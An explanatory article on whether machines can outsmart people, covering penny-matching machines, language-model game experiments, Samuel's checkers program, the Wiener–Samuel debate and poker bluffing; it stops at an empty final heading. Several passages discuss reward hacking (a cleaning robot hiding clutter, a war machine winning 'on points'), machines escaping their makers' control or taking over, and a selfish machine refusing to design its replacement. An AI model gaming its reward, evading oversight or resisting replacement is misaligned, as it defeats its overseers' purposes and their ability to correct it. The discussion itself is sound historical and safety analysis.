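# Whether and how machines might learn to outsmart people, and whether to encourage it

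## What it means to outsmart someone

To outsmart someone is to get a better result than they do by choosing better, when each side's result depends on both sides' choices. A chess player does this by setting a trap that the opponent misses, and a buyer does it by correctly guessing how badly the seller needs the money. Machines have outsmarted people in small ways since the 1950s, when two engineers at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built relay machines to play a coin-guessing game against their colleagues. Programs now beat champions at board games, and others bargain and argue with people in ordinary language. Two open questions are whether machines can learn to outsmart people wherever results depend on both sides' choices, and whether anyone should want them to.

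### Strategic settings

Game theorists call these situations strategic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines them as situations in which each player's outcome depends on their own choices and everyone else's. Examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* include chess, elections, wage bargaining and the arms race. A crossword can be very hard, but it is not strategic, because the answers stay the same whatever the solver does.

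A bet between two friends is zero-sum because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most situations in life are mixed-motive, meaning that the sides' interests partly conflict and partly agree. An employer and a job applicant want different salaries, yet both lose if the talks collapse. "Getting the better of" someone is therefore hard to define outside zero-sum games, since a negotiator can win every exchange and still leave without a deal.

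Settings also differ in what the players can see. Chess has open information, since both players see the whole board. A card game has hidden information, facts that one player knows and another does not, which makes bluffing possible.

### Matching pennies and the ceiling on cleverness

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. If the coins match, the matcher wins the other player's penny. If they differ, the other player wins the matcher's. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability *p* and the opponent with probability *q*. The matcher's average gain per play, in pennies, is

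$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

An opponent who shows heads 60 percent of the time has a *q* of 0.6. A matcher who notices can show heads every time and gain an average of 0.2 pennies per play, or 20 pennies over a hundred plays. The opponent's strategy is exploitable, meaning that someone who knew it could beat it. But if the opponent mixes evenly, *q* is 0.5 and the second bracket is zero, so the product is zero whatever the matcher does, however intelligent the matcher is. An opponent who mixes evenly also cannot profit from a foolish matcher.

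People are bad at mixing their choices evenly, and the Bell Laboratories machines exploited this. David Hagelbarger, who built the earlier one, described it in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* as a step toward computers that adjust to a changing environment, which he thought a telephone company with many different customers could use. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs how it worked. The machine sorted every moment into one of eight states, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each state it kept a running count of whether repeating or changing would have won. If it had won on both of its last two visits to a state, it followed the count. If it had won on only one, it followed the count with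 three-to-one odds. If it had lost on both, it chose at random, the one strategy nobody can beat.

An earlier penny-matching machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). That is only 53 percent, but luck alone would have given about 4,900 wins, give or take 50, so the edge was real. Tian and colleagues' own program estimates how many steps ahead a person is reasoning ("she expects me to repeat myself, so she will...") and revises the estimate after every play. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

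A machine that looks for patterns in its opponent's play also has patterns in its own. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays, and it beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. When Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, Shannon's design won all ten of their 200-play matches.

Tic-tac-toe limits outsmarting in a different way. Nothing is hidden and players don't need to randomize, but the game is small enough for a player to consider every line, so two careful players always draw. In his 1953 survey *Computers and Automata*, Shannon noted that a machine can play it from a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every position. A child who has learned the dictionary will never lose, however good the opponent is. Chess also has a best possible result, but it has too many positions for anyone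 to calculate that result in full, so one player can still be better than another.

### How machines choose

Where no dictionary exists, a program can search, which means looking ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's best replies, and its own best answers. The number of lines multiplies with every move, so the program has to stop somewhere and judge the position it has reached, which is called evaluation. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the early method in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The programmer gives numerical weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, and the program picks the play with the highest total. A learning machine also adjusts the weights to fit the record of won and lost games.

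Modern programs mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, such as one point for a win. In self-play, the program practices against copies of itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led much of this work at the AI company DeepMind, as saying that the process finds new ideas by keeping whatever works and building millions of small discoveries on top of one another. The method needs no human teacher, and the program's opponent improves as fast as it does. But it does need a score that the computer can calculate, so it can be used for card games but not for situations that have no such score, such as a marriage.

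A language model is an AI system that learns from text to read and write ordinary language. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random, weighted by probability. Developers can also make it act as an agent that takes steps toward a goal. The most capable general models at a given time are called frontier models.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might seem well suited to matching pennies. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a lopsided version of the game. Three were models that anyone can download, and three were commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), none of which is its maker's strongest. In one variant, the matcher earns $80 for matching on one side, $20 for matching on the other and $10 for a mismatch. The opponent earns $20 for a mismatch and $10 for a match,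 on either side. The $80 prize is meant to tempt the matcher to favor one side. Because the opponent's payoffs are the same on both sides, the matcher can avoid being exploited only by choosing each side half the time, however large the prize on one of them.

With prizes in this ratio, the models chose the baited side in 95 to 99.7 percent of their replies when they reasoned first. People chose it 96 percent of the time in an earlier experiment. An opponent who knew this would mismatch every time, cutting the matcher's expected earnings from $18.75 to $10.

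A player may know the unbeatable strategy and still be easy to beat. In the sample of reasoning that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the correct mix every time and then argued for a single choice anyway. Access to a random-number generator helped the models that used it. With it, Haiku and Luna gave an opponent no detectable profit. The other four still let an informed opponent earn roughly 4 to 14 percent more than it should have, and three of them often didn't use the generator when the prize was large.

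### Measuring strength

For games with many players, the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 1/(1+1), or one half. For a rating gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 10⁻¹, or 0.1, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should collect about 91 points and the weaker one 9. The formula gives only the total, which could come from 91 wins and 9 losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

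An Elo rating summarizes a player's results against the opponents they have met. It can miss a weakness that none of those opponents thought to attack, so a player with a very high rating can still have an exploitable strategy. How high a rating can go also depends on how much room the game leaves for better play. A gap of 400 points could not last among careful tic-tac-toe players, because every game would end in a draw and pull their ratings together.

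A program is superhuman at a task if it is reliably better than the best people at that task under stated conditions. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence.

### Four things that "smarter than us" can mean

Arguments about machines outsmarting people tend to slide between four abilities, and a machine can have one without the others.

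It is easiest to accept that machines can outsmart people by calculating faster. Wiener pointed out that a machine can beat people at a task just by being quicker and more precise, without being more intelligent in any way. He worried about oversight, since people may work out what a machine was doing only after it has finished.

Better judgment means picking good moves without calculating everything. One of the earliest examples is a machine that Shannon and his colleague E. F. Moore built to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of pieces. The machine barely calculated. It treated the pieces as positive and negative electric charges and moved at a particular balance point in the resulting field. Going first, it won about 70 percent of its games against people. Its positional play was good but it was weak in the endgame, where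 exact calculation matters, which is roughly the opposite of what people expect from a computer. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby reserved the word "outplay" for winning by better judgment than the designer could supply.

Another way to outsmart an opponent is to know them better. Wiener's example was Admiral Nelson, who took risks at sea that would have been reckless against a perfect enemy, because he knew from the record how inexperienced his actual enemies were. More recently, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people from an earlier study, in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with built-in habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the people did, mainly because they learned to exploit those habits sooner;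 people who kept playing ended up with a similar win rate. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

Wang and colleagues then searched for the simplest computer programs that could predict each player's moves. The program that fitted people tracked only how often the opponent chose each move, while those that fitted the Gemini models tracked which move tended to follow which. This difference is a plausible but unproven explanation of the models' advantage, because a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does. Foster's experiment shows that a player can be good at reading an opponent without being hard to read.

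The fourth ability is success outside the setting in which the machine learned its skill, and game results are a weaker guide to this than to the other abilities. Hagelbarger's machine could only match pennies. Language models are far more general, but small changes of wording can still alter their choices. When Foster had Qwen3.8 answer immediately, without reasoning, it chose the same action 29 percentage points less often when the action was labeled J than when it was labeled F. The problem is worse in war. Wiener observed that nobody could train a machine on real push-button wars, because fighting enough of them for it to learn from would probably kill everyone. The machine would have to learn from war games, and its success would depend on whether they resembled the real war.

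### Why ability does not settle whether to want it

If machines come to outsmart people in most strategic settings, whether that is welcome will depend on whom the machines work for and what they are trying to achieve. We can't learn either from a measure of playing strength.

A machine may act for its user, as when someone sends a capable program to negotiate a salary. That person has reason to be pleased, and in a mixed-motive setting the employer may be too, if the program finds a deal that both had missed. In a zero-sum setting the user's gain is another person's loss, and if both sides have equally good machines, neither gains an advantage. Even a loyal machine can be a liability. Foster argues that if thousands of people delegate to the same model, an opponent who learns its habits from one of them may be able to exploit the rest.

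A machine may also act against its user. A shopping assistant that secretly served the shops could use the same skill at reading people to find out the most its owner would pay. Wiener thought there was a conflict even without dishonest sellers, because people want a machine to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, and he did not think it could be completely both. He compared their position to that of a Roman who owned a Greek philosopher cleverer than himself.

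The machine may also pursue a goal that nobody intended. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could earn the reward by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. More skill does not help, because a better optimizer is better at finding places to hide things. Wiener's example was again the war machine. If the rules for winning the practice game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may sacrifice national survival to win "a nominal victory on points". Because such a machine may act too fast for anyone to step in, he concluded that people should be quite sure of the purpose they give it before they switch it on.

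## A checkers program that outplayed its author, and the dispute of 1960

In 1952 Ashby asked a conference of cyberneticists in New York whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and he published a paper on the question the same year. He set aside machines that win by calculating more, since it is no mystery that a designer who can see three moves ahead will lose to a machine that calculates five. He wanted to know whether a machine could come to judge positions better than its designer, when the designer seems to be the only source of its judgment.

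He thought it could. The machine needs a source of random changes to its way of playing, and it needs to keep the changes that win games and drop those that lose them. If the designer doesn't know whether a pair of bishops is worth more than a pair of knights, the machine can try many values at random, play a batch of games with each and keep whichever wins most. The designer has to supply only the test, which in chess is checkmate. Natural selection produced chess players in much the same way, from creatures that couldn't play chess.

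Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener on anti-aircraft prediction during the Second World War, objected that nobody can separate strategy from analysis. A maxim like "keep your pieces mobile" is useful because a long enough analysis would usually favor the mobile side. On this view, judgment is a summary of earlier analysis, and Ashby's line between outplaying and out-calculating is hard to draw. Testing the argument required a program that actually learned a game, and such a program existed within three years.

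### How Samuel's program chose its moves

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on machine learning in his spare time. By 1955 he had a checkers program that learned. He showed it on television the next year and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Checkers has simpler rules than chess, so he could concentrate on the learning. The game was still far too large for a dictionary of right moves like the one for tic-tac-toe. Samuel estimated that exploring it completely would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second.

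The program searched a few moves ahead. In the opening it normally looked at three: its own move, the opponent's reply and its own next move. If a capture was pending, it searched further, sometimes as far as 20 moves, because counting the pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading. It took about 30 seconds per move.

It then scored each position it had reached with a weighted sum of the kind that Wiener described, in which each feature was measured as the difference between the two sides. The program worked backward from these scores, assuming that it would always choose the highest score available and its opponent the lowest, since the opponent would not help it reach the best position. If the opponent could answer a move in two ways, one leading to +50 and the other to −20, the move was worth −20.

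Samuel fixed the most important weight himself. The program always scored a position higher for having more pieces than the opponent, with two kings worth three ordinary pieces. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that weight, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and would have learned to play it better and better. He regarded the weight as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

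### Two ways of learning

The simpler method was rote learning. The program stored positions from its games with the scores its look-ahead had produced. When a later three-move search ended at one of these positions, the stored score already included three moves of look-ahead, so the program was in effect searching six moves ahead. It then stored the position where the search had started with this six-move score, and further games could extend the look-ahead again. Bigelow could have used this method as an example, since what looked like judgment was old calculation read from a tape.

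With rote learning, the program could fail to finish a game it was winning. Two kings against one is nearly always a win, so once the program had stored enough of those positions, every move looked equally good and it could move aimlessly. Samuel fixed this by subtracting a little from the score for each move of delay. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program opened very well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that improving the middle game significantly would take at least 20 times as many positions.

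His other method adjusted the weights, which let the program apply its experience to positions it had never seen. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights during each game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights for the next game. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark. After three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a deliberately crude change in case Alpha had settled on weights that no small adjustment would improve.

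This is close to Ashby's scheme, but relying on pure chance would have been far too slow. Sixteen weights with eight possible values each give 8¹⁶ combinations, about 280 trillion, and each would take several games to test. Samuel learned more from each game by comparing the program's own scores. Looking several moves ahead gives a more reliable score than evaluating the current board directly, even when both use the same formula. So on each of Alpha's turns, the program compared the score it had saved on the previous turn with the look-ahead score for the current position. Samuel called the difference delta. An average game produced about 20 corrections, while Ashby's method would have had only a single win or loss to use.

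To illustrate one correction with invented numbers, suppose the pieces are level and only two other features count, mobility and control of the center. For each, the program keeps a running record of how often the feature has pointed the right way, from −1 (always wrong) to +1 (always right). The saved score of the earlier position is 40, with mobility adding 48 and control of the center subtracting 8. One turn later, the look-ahead gives 64. Delta is +24, so the earlier position was better than it had seemed, which means mobility pointed the right way and control of the center pointed the wrong way.

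| | Mobility | Control of the center |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in the earlier position | +3 | −2 |
| Weight before | 16 | 4 |
| Contribution to the score | +48 | −8 |
| Record before | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Record after | 0.625 | 0.172 |
| Weight after | 16 | 2 |

The program updates each record *C* by

$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}} + \frac{s - C_{\text{old}}}{N}$$

where *s* is +1 if the feature pointed the right way and −1 if it did not. *N* starts at 16 and rises with use to at most 256, so that recent games never stop mattering. Mobility's record becomes 0.60 + 0.40/16 = 0.625, and the center's becomes 0.25 − 1.25/16, or about 0.172.

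The feature with the best record gets the maximum weight, here 16. For each other feature, the program divides the maximum by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the ratio of the best record to that feature's own record, rounded down. Before the correction, the center's ratio was 2.4, so its weight was 16/4 = 4. Now the ratio is about 3.6, so the weight falls to 16/8 = 2. The new weights would score the earlier position at 48 − 4 = 44, slightly closer to 64.

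A positive delta can also mean that the opponent has just blundered, and bad play often misled the first version of the program. Samuel therefore made it learn less from positive deltas than from negative ones. In the example, his revised rule would lower the center's record and leave mobility's unchanged. The program also changed which features it used. It had 16 in use at a time and 22 in reserve, and a feature that repeatedly ranked last went to the back of the reserve queue.

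Samuel mentioned a loophole in a footnote. A program that has to make its early scores agree with its later ones could succeed by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. It would then predict its later scores perfectly without learning to play checkers well. The fixed weight on pieces prevented this.

### How good it became

Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter, but hadn't told it how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad. Two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played a first series of 28 games against each other, starting extremely poorly. Some fairly good amateurs who tried the program between the fifteenth and twenty-first games agreed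 that it was "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. It still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Samuel was, by his own account, not a very good checkers player, so beating him was not a high standard. Reports differ on how long the program kept beating him. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that it beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period, until he had some more instruction and practice and could beat it again. Gilbert Burck wrote in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), an article for the business magazine Fortune, that it beat him consistently. Samuel kept changing the program, so both accounts may be right for the times they describe.

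Strong players had little trouble with the program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel recorded that the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail in 1965, though it drew a hurried game with him over the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat later versions twice.

It is harder to say whether the program outplayed Samuel in Ashby's sense. Burck reports that Samuel credited its success to memory, accuracy and speed, and denied that it used any technique unknown to people. But Alpha and Beta searched in the same way, so extra calculation could hardly explain Alpha's wins. Alpha won 16 games of the first series and lost 12, which luck could easily produce. In a second series, after Samuel had repaired the learning rule, it won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. A programming error kept Beta on old weights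 for part of that series, but new weights beating old ones is still what we would expect if judgment had improved. Nobody can tell how much of Samuel's defeat was due to the program's judgment, because we have no match, at equal look-ahead, between the learned weights and the best he could have chosen by hand.

Bigelow had a point too, because the program's judgment was condensed analysis. The corrections were meant to make a quick score agree with one from a deeper search, and Samuel remarked that a perfect version would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game. The program's judgment could still be better than its designer's, because the program had done analysis that he had not.

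That judgment was limited, though, because people had written every feature on the list. By 1967 Samuel had made no progress in getting the program to invent its own. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they could not explain what they knew in a way he could use. Much of the improvement he reported came from better searching. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, skips lines of play that one of the players would never allow. He calculated that in a game with eight choices per move, ideal pruning would let the program look about 10 moves ahead in five minutes, a search that would otherwise take more than 1,000 hours. Programs that need no list of features written by people came much later, including one that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego without human teachers.

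### Wiener's warning

Wiener discussed the checkers program in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and Science printed a version of the lecture the following May. He attacked a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many took this to mean that a man-made machine must always remain under human control, and they dismissed Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines taking over. But the mathematician Alan Turing, whom *Irony with a Point* quotes, had also cited Butler, and he expected machines to outstrip people's "feeble powers" and at some stage to take control.

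Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and cited Samuel's program as evidence. It had beaten Samuel, and those who had played against it found it original in its tactics and in how it came to weigh the features. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the completely effective control of their makers.

He claimed only that people might understand the machines too late, not that the machines were beyond understanding. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because he cannot feel the position of his legs. Like those muscles, an off switch can work and still be no help if the operator doesn't know when to press it.

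Speed is most dangerous when a machine pursues the wrong goal, and Wiener thought this would happen easily because a machine pursues the goal people state, not the one they intend. A program that maximizes a bottle factory's output may bankrupt the owner with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a talisman to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

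Both worries lay behind his warning about a machine trained on war games. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he added that the definition of victory would have to include survival explicitly, or the machine might win by exterminating its own side. He doubted that anyone could write such a game well. War games had always lagged behind real wars, and there were no experts on atomic war, because nobody had fought one in which both sides used the bomb. He thought fail-safe devices would be of little use, since they guard only against dangers that people have already recognized. The same doubts apply to the nuclear crises that researchers now simulate with language models.

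Wiener also argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together, which was the point of his comparison with the Roman's clever Greek slave. He wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines came to operate at a higher level.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in Science that September, defending the belief Wiener had attacked. In passages reproduced by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. He held that any intentions it seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who believes otherwise, he argued, must either believe in magic or think that the human will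 is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

He held this position for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he wrote that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981, commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. Samuel also complained that people who shared Wiener's view were blaming the computer for man's failings. He was kinder in 1984, when he commented on three pieces from the 1950s about automatic machinery and its effects on the economy. He wrote that some of Wiener's concerns had proved unnecessary, or that perhaps Wiener's "timely warnings" had saved people from some of the troubles.

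### Where the two men contradicted each other

Much of the dispute comes from confusing where a machine's goals come from with whether anyone can foresee what it will do. Both men could be right about the checkers program. Samuel wrote the rule that adjusted the weights, so every weight followed from his rule and the games, but he could not have predicted the weights. During the first series, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some time, and two returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed, so that what had counted in a position's favor now counted against it. The claim that nothing came out that was not put in is true if "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules and the data, but it would be equally true of a program that bankrupted its owner. Samuel's own program is a counterexample if "put in" covers only what the programmer had in mind.

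Wiener granted that in one sense the designer builds in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but he denied that the designer must have foreseen its habits. He argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, Samuel should have had no difficulty in winning. This doesn't follow, since a person can know exactly how a pocket calculator works and still lose to it at long division. The program's shifting weights are better evidence that Samuel didn't foresee its habits.

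Samuel's reply also did not address Wiener's main worry. The bottle factory has no will, but it does what its program specifies, and the owner specified bottles when he wanted profit. Subsidiary intentions make this problem worse, since a programmer who writes rules for deriving them may never look at the results. Samuel had met the problem himself when he realized that counting the squares on the board would satisfy his learning rule. He could prevent this because he knew that having more pieces is good in checkers, but few activities outside games have such a dependable measure.

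Wiener and Samuel agreed more about the source of the danger than either admitted. In 1952 Wiener had written that machines threatened people as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not through a will of their own. Samuel quoted the line in 1981 and said the conclusion was still valid, but he took it as a reason not to blame machines, while Wiener took it as a reason to be careful with them.

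Wiener and Samuel did disagree about control. Wiener thought that a learning machine partly escapes its maker, while Samuel thought that people's control would grow with their understanding. The checkers program gives some support to each view. Its early learning was unexpectedly erratic, and at one stage the weights oscillated like a badly designed electric circuit. Samuel found and fixed several of the causes, but he could take as long as he liked, and losing a game of checkers does no harm. Wiener's argument was about machines whose actions are too fast to follow and impossible to undo, so repairs made between series of games are weak evidence about whether people could control such machines.

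They also disagreed about whether a machine could dominate the people it was supposed to serve. Wiener's case was weak. The Greek slave had wishes before anyone bought him, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would acquire wishes by becoming more capable. Samuel's case was not much better. Given his choice between magic and mechanical people, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI research, would have accepted the second. According to Burck, they held that people are no more or less determinate than computers and that their genes program them at birth. If a mechanical process gave people wills, the absence of magic does not show that a machine can't have a will.

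In Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell later took up Wiener's warning and proposed building machines that have no purpose of their own and aim only at realizing human values. Samuel had regarded the lack of such a purpose as a fact about machines, while Russell makes it a principle that designers have to follow.

### How contemporaries judged the prospect

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the cliché often heard at computing symposia, that computers merely follow their programs unless they break down, had begun to wear thin. Programs had found better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. One showed that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Good suggested that people would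 tend to credit a machine with judgment when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. By that definition, Samuel's program had at least some judgment. Good also answered the objection that machines can't have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, replying that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive.

Good was far more hopeful than Wiener. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a human baby would be largely a matter of money, and a baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. "An explosive development in science" would follow, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. He expected overpopulation and unemployment as side effects, and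 hoped the machines would give useful advice about both. Because rival machines might come into conflict, he eventually wanted only one, under the control of the United Nations. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and thought it would be well worth the money.

That date passed without any such machine. A more serious problem is that the plan requires the machines to be, in Good's words, "properly 'motivated'", and he did not explain how anyone would ensure this. He noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That would get around the refusal, but the larger machine would still be selfish.

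Two years later, Burck dismissed the fear of mass unemployment and considered whether computers would become intelligent enough to push people into a humiliating role. Experts were badly split. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He stood by this with three years left, although no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years.

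Samuel told Burck that people would stay on top, because teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to require more understanding than the machine itself will have. This was an odd claim from Samuel, who played mediocre checkers but understood learning procedures well enough to produce a program that beat him. Ashby's method needs even less understanding, since the designer supplies only a test of success. Samuel conceded that an artificial brain as complex as a human one might act independently of its makers, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

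Burck also worried that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told him that if machines really thought as men do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. But a computer pursues only its assigned problem, which is fine in technical work but dangerous in military or moral decisions. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in Science, had warned that a computer's neat answers tempt people to skip value judgments, and that military systems might react before the people nominally in charge had time to decide.

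Burck found these warnings one-sided, though he thought only fools would ignore them. Competition reassured him, because he thought a company that handed its decisions over to a machine would easily lose to smarter rivals. That is true only while the machine's judgment is worse than the managers'. If it became better, the companies that kept deciding for themselves would be at a disadvantage.

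## Stratego: learning to bluff without human teachers

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. The best human players of Stratego, a board wargame with hidden pieces, remained better than computers until 2025. In chess and Go, the best move depends only on the board, but when cards or pieces are hidden, the value of a move also depends on what the opponent believes about them. If a player advances only strong pieces, the opponent will soon retreat from every piece that advances, so a good player sometimes has to mislead.

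### Why looking ahead is not enough

A chess program can search from the current position and ignore how the players got there. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) use a version of matching pennies to show why this fails when information is hidden. The matcher scores 1 for matching on heads, 2 for matching on tails and 0 for a mismatch. The opponent chooses first, in secret, and normally shows heads two-thirds of the time. Against that opponent, heads and tails both score the matcher an average of 2/3. A search that assumes the opponent won't change therefore rates them equally, and the program could show tails every time. But an opponent who notices can switch to heads, leaving the matcher with 0. The matcher can guarantee an average of 2/3 only by also showing heads two-thirds of the time.

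Stratego players face the same difficulty. Whether a player should attack an advancing piece depends on how often the opponent would have advanced a weak one. The value of a decision therefore depends partly on what the players would have done in situations that never arose, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*.

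### The arithmetic of bluffing

Suppose one bet is left in a poker hand. The bettor's cards are either sure to win or sure to lose, and only the bettor knows which. The pot holds *P*, and the bettor can bet *B* or decline, in which case the better cards take the pot. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in *B* as well.

Let *x* be the fraction of the bettor's bets that are bluffs. A call wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* against a strong hand, so its average gain is

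$$x(P+B)-(1-x)B$$

This is zero when *x* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). The opponent should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than that, and always call if the bettor bluffs more often.

The same reasoning gives the right rate of calling. A bluff wins *P* if the opponent folds and loses *B* if the opponent calls. If the opponent calls a fraction *c* of the time, the bluff gains on average

$$(1-c)P-cB$$

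which is zero when *c* = *P*/(*P* + *B*).

With a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, one third of the bets should be bluffs, and the opponent should call half of them. To see what a player who never bluffs loses, suppose the bettor gets the winning hand half the time and always bets it. Bluffing with half of the losing hands then makes one bet in three a bluff. The bettor's average winnings per hand are:

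| Bettor's strategy | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 50 | 100 |
| Bluffs with half of the losing hands | 75 | 75 |
| Bluffs with every losing hand | 100 | 50 |

If the bettor never bluffs, an opponent who notices will always fold, and the bettor will make 50 instead of 75. A bettor who bluffs every time will also make only 50 against an opponent who notices, and only the middle strategy guarantees 75.

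Against an opponent who calls exactly half the time, all three strategies earn 75, so the bluffs earn nothing directly. Bluffing helps because the opponent can no longer safely fold whenever the bettor has a strong hand. The bettor doesn't need to enjoy fooling people or even have a concept of lying to play this way.

### Libratus and Pluribus

According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. In this form of poker, players can bet everything they have at any time. Computers had lost a similar competition in 2015. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalls that the margin of Libratus's win shocked the poker world.

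The humans lost even though, at the end of each day, Brown's team gave them a log of every hand the program had held, including hands it folded or won without showing, which would normally stay hidden. The table helps explain why, because a player who bluffs at the right rate can reveal that rate without losing anything.

Libratus also made huge bets. Brown explains that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of one or two hundred. Good players had associated such bets with bad play. In the simple game above, a player who bets 10,000 into a pot of 100 can be bluffing 49.8 percent of the time, and the opponent should call only about 1 percent of these bets. The bettor's guaranteed average rises from 75 to 99.5. The gain is smaller in real poker, since the opponent may hold the better hand, but the calculation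 shows why a huge bet can be sound when made with the right mixture of hands. Professionals have since taken up the tactic, and many now train with programs.

Pluribus, built by the same two researchers, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 and also used large bets. In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfectly balanced strategy cannot lose on average. There is no such guarantee with six players, because two opponents' choices can combine to hurt a third, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

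Programs like Libratus start with a strategy computed in advance and refine it during the hand. Kubicek and colleagues describe a safeguard against the matching-pennies trap. In its calculations, the program lets the opponent choose between playing on and taking a fixed payoff based on the original strategy. The refined strategy then has to work against whichever hands the opponent would choose to continue with, so it is no easier to exploit than the original. The computation these methods need grows with the number of hidden hands or setups a player might have. A Texas hold'em player's two cards make 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways.

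### The rules, and a program that fell short

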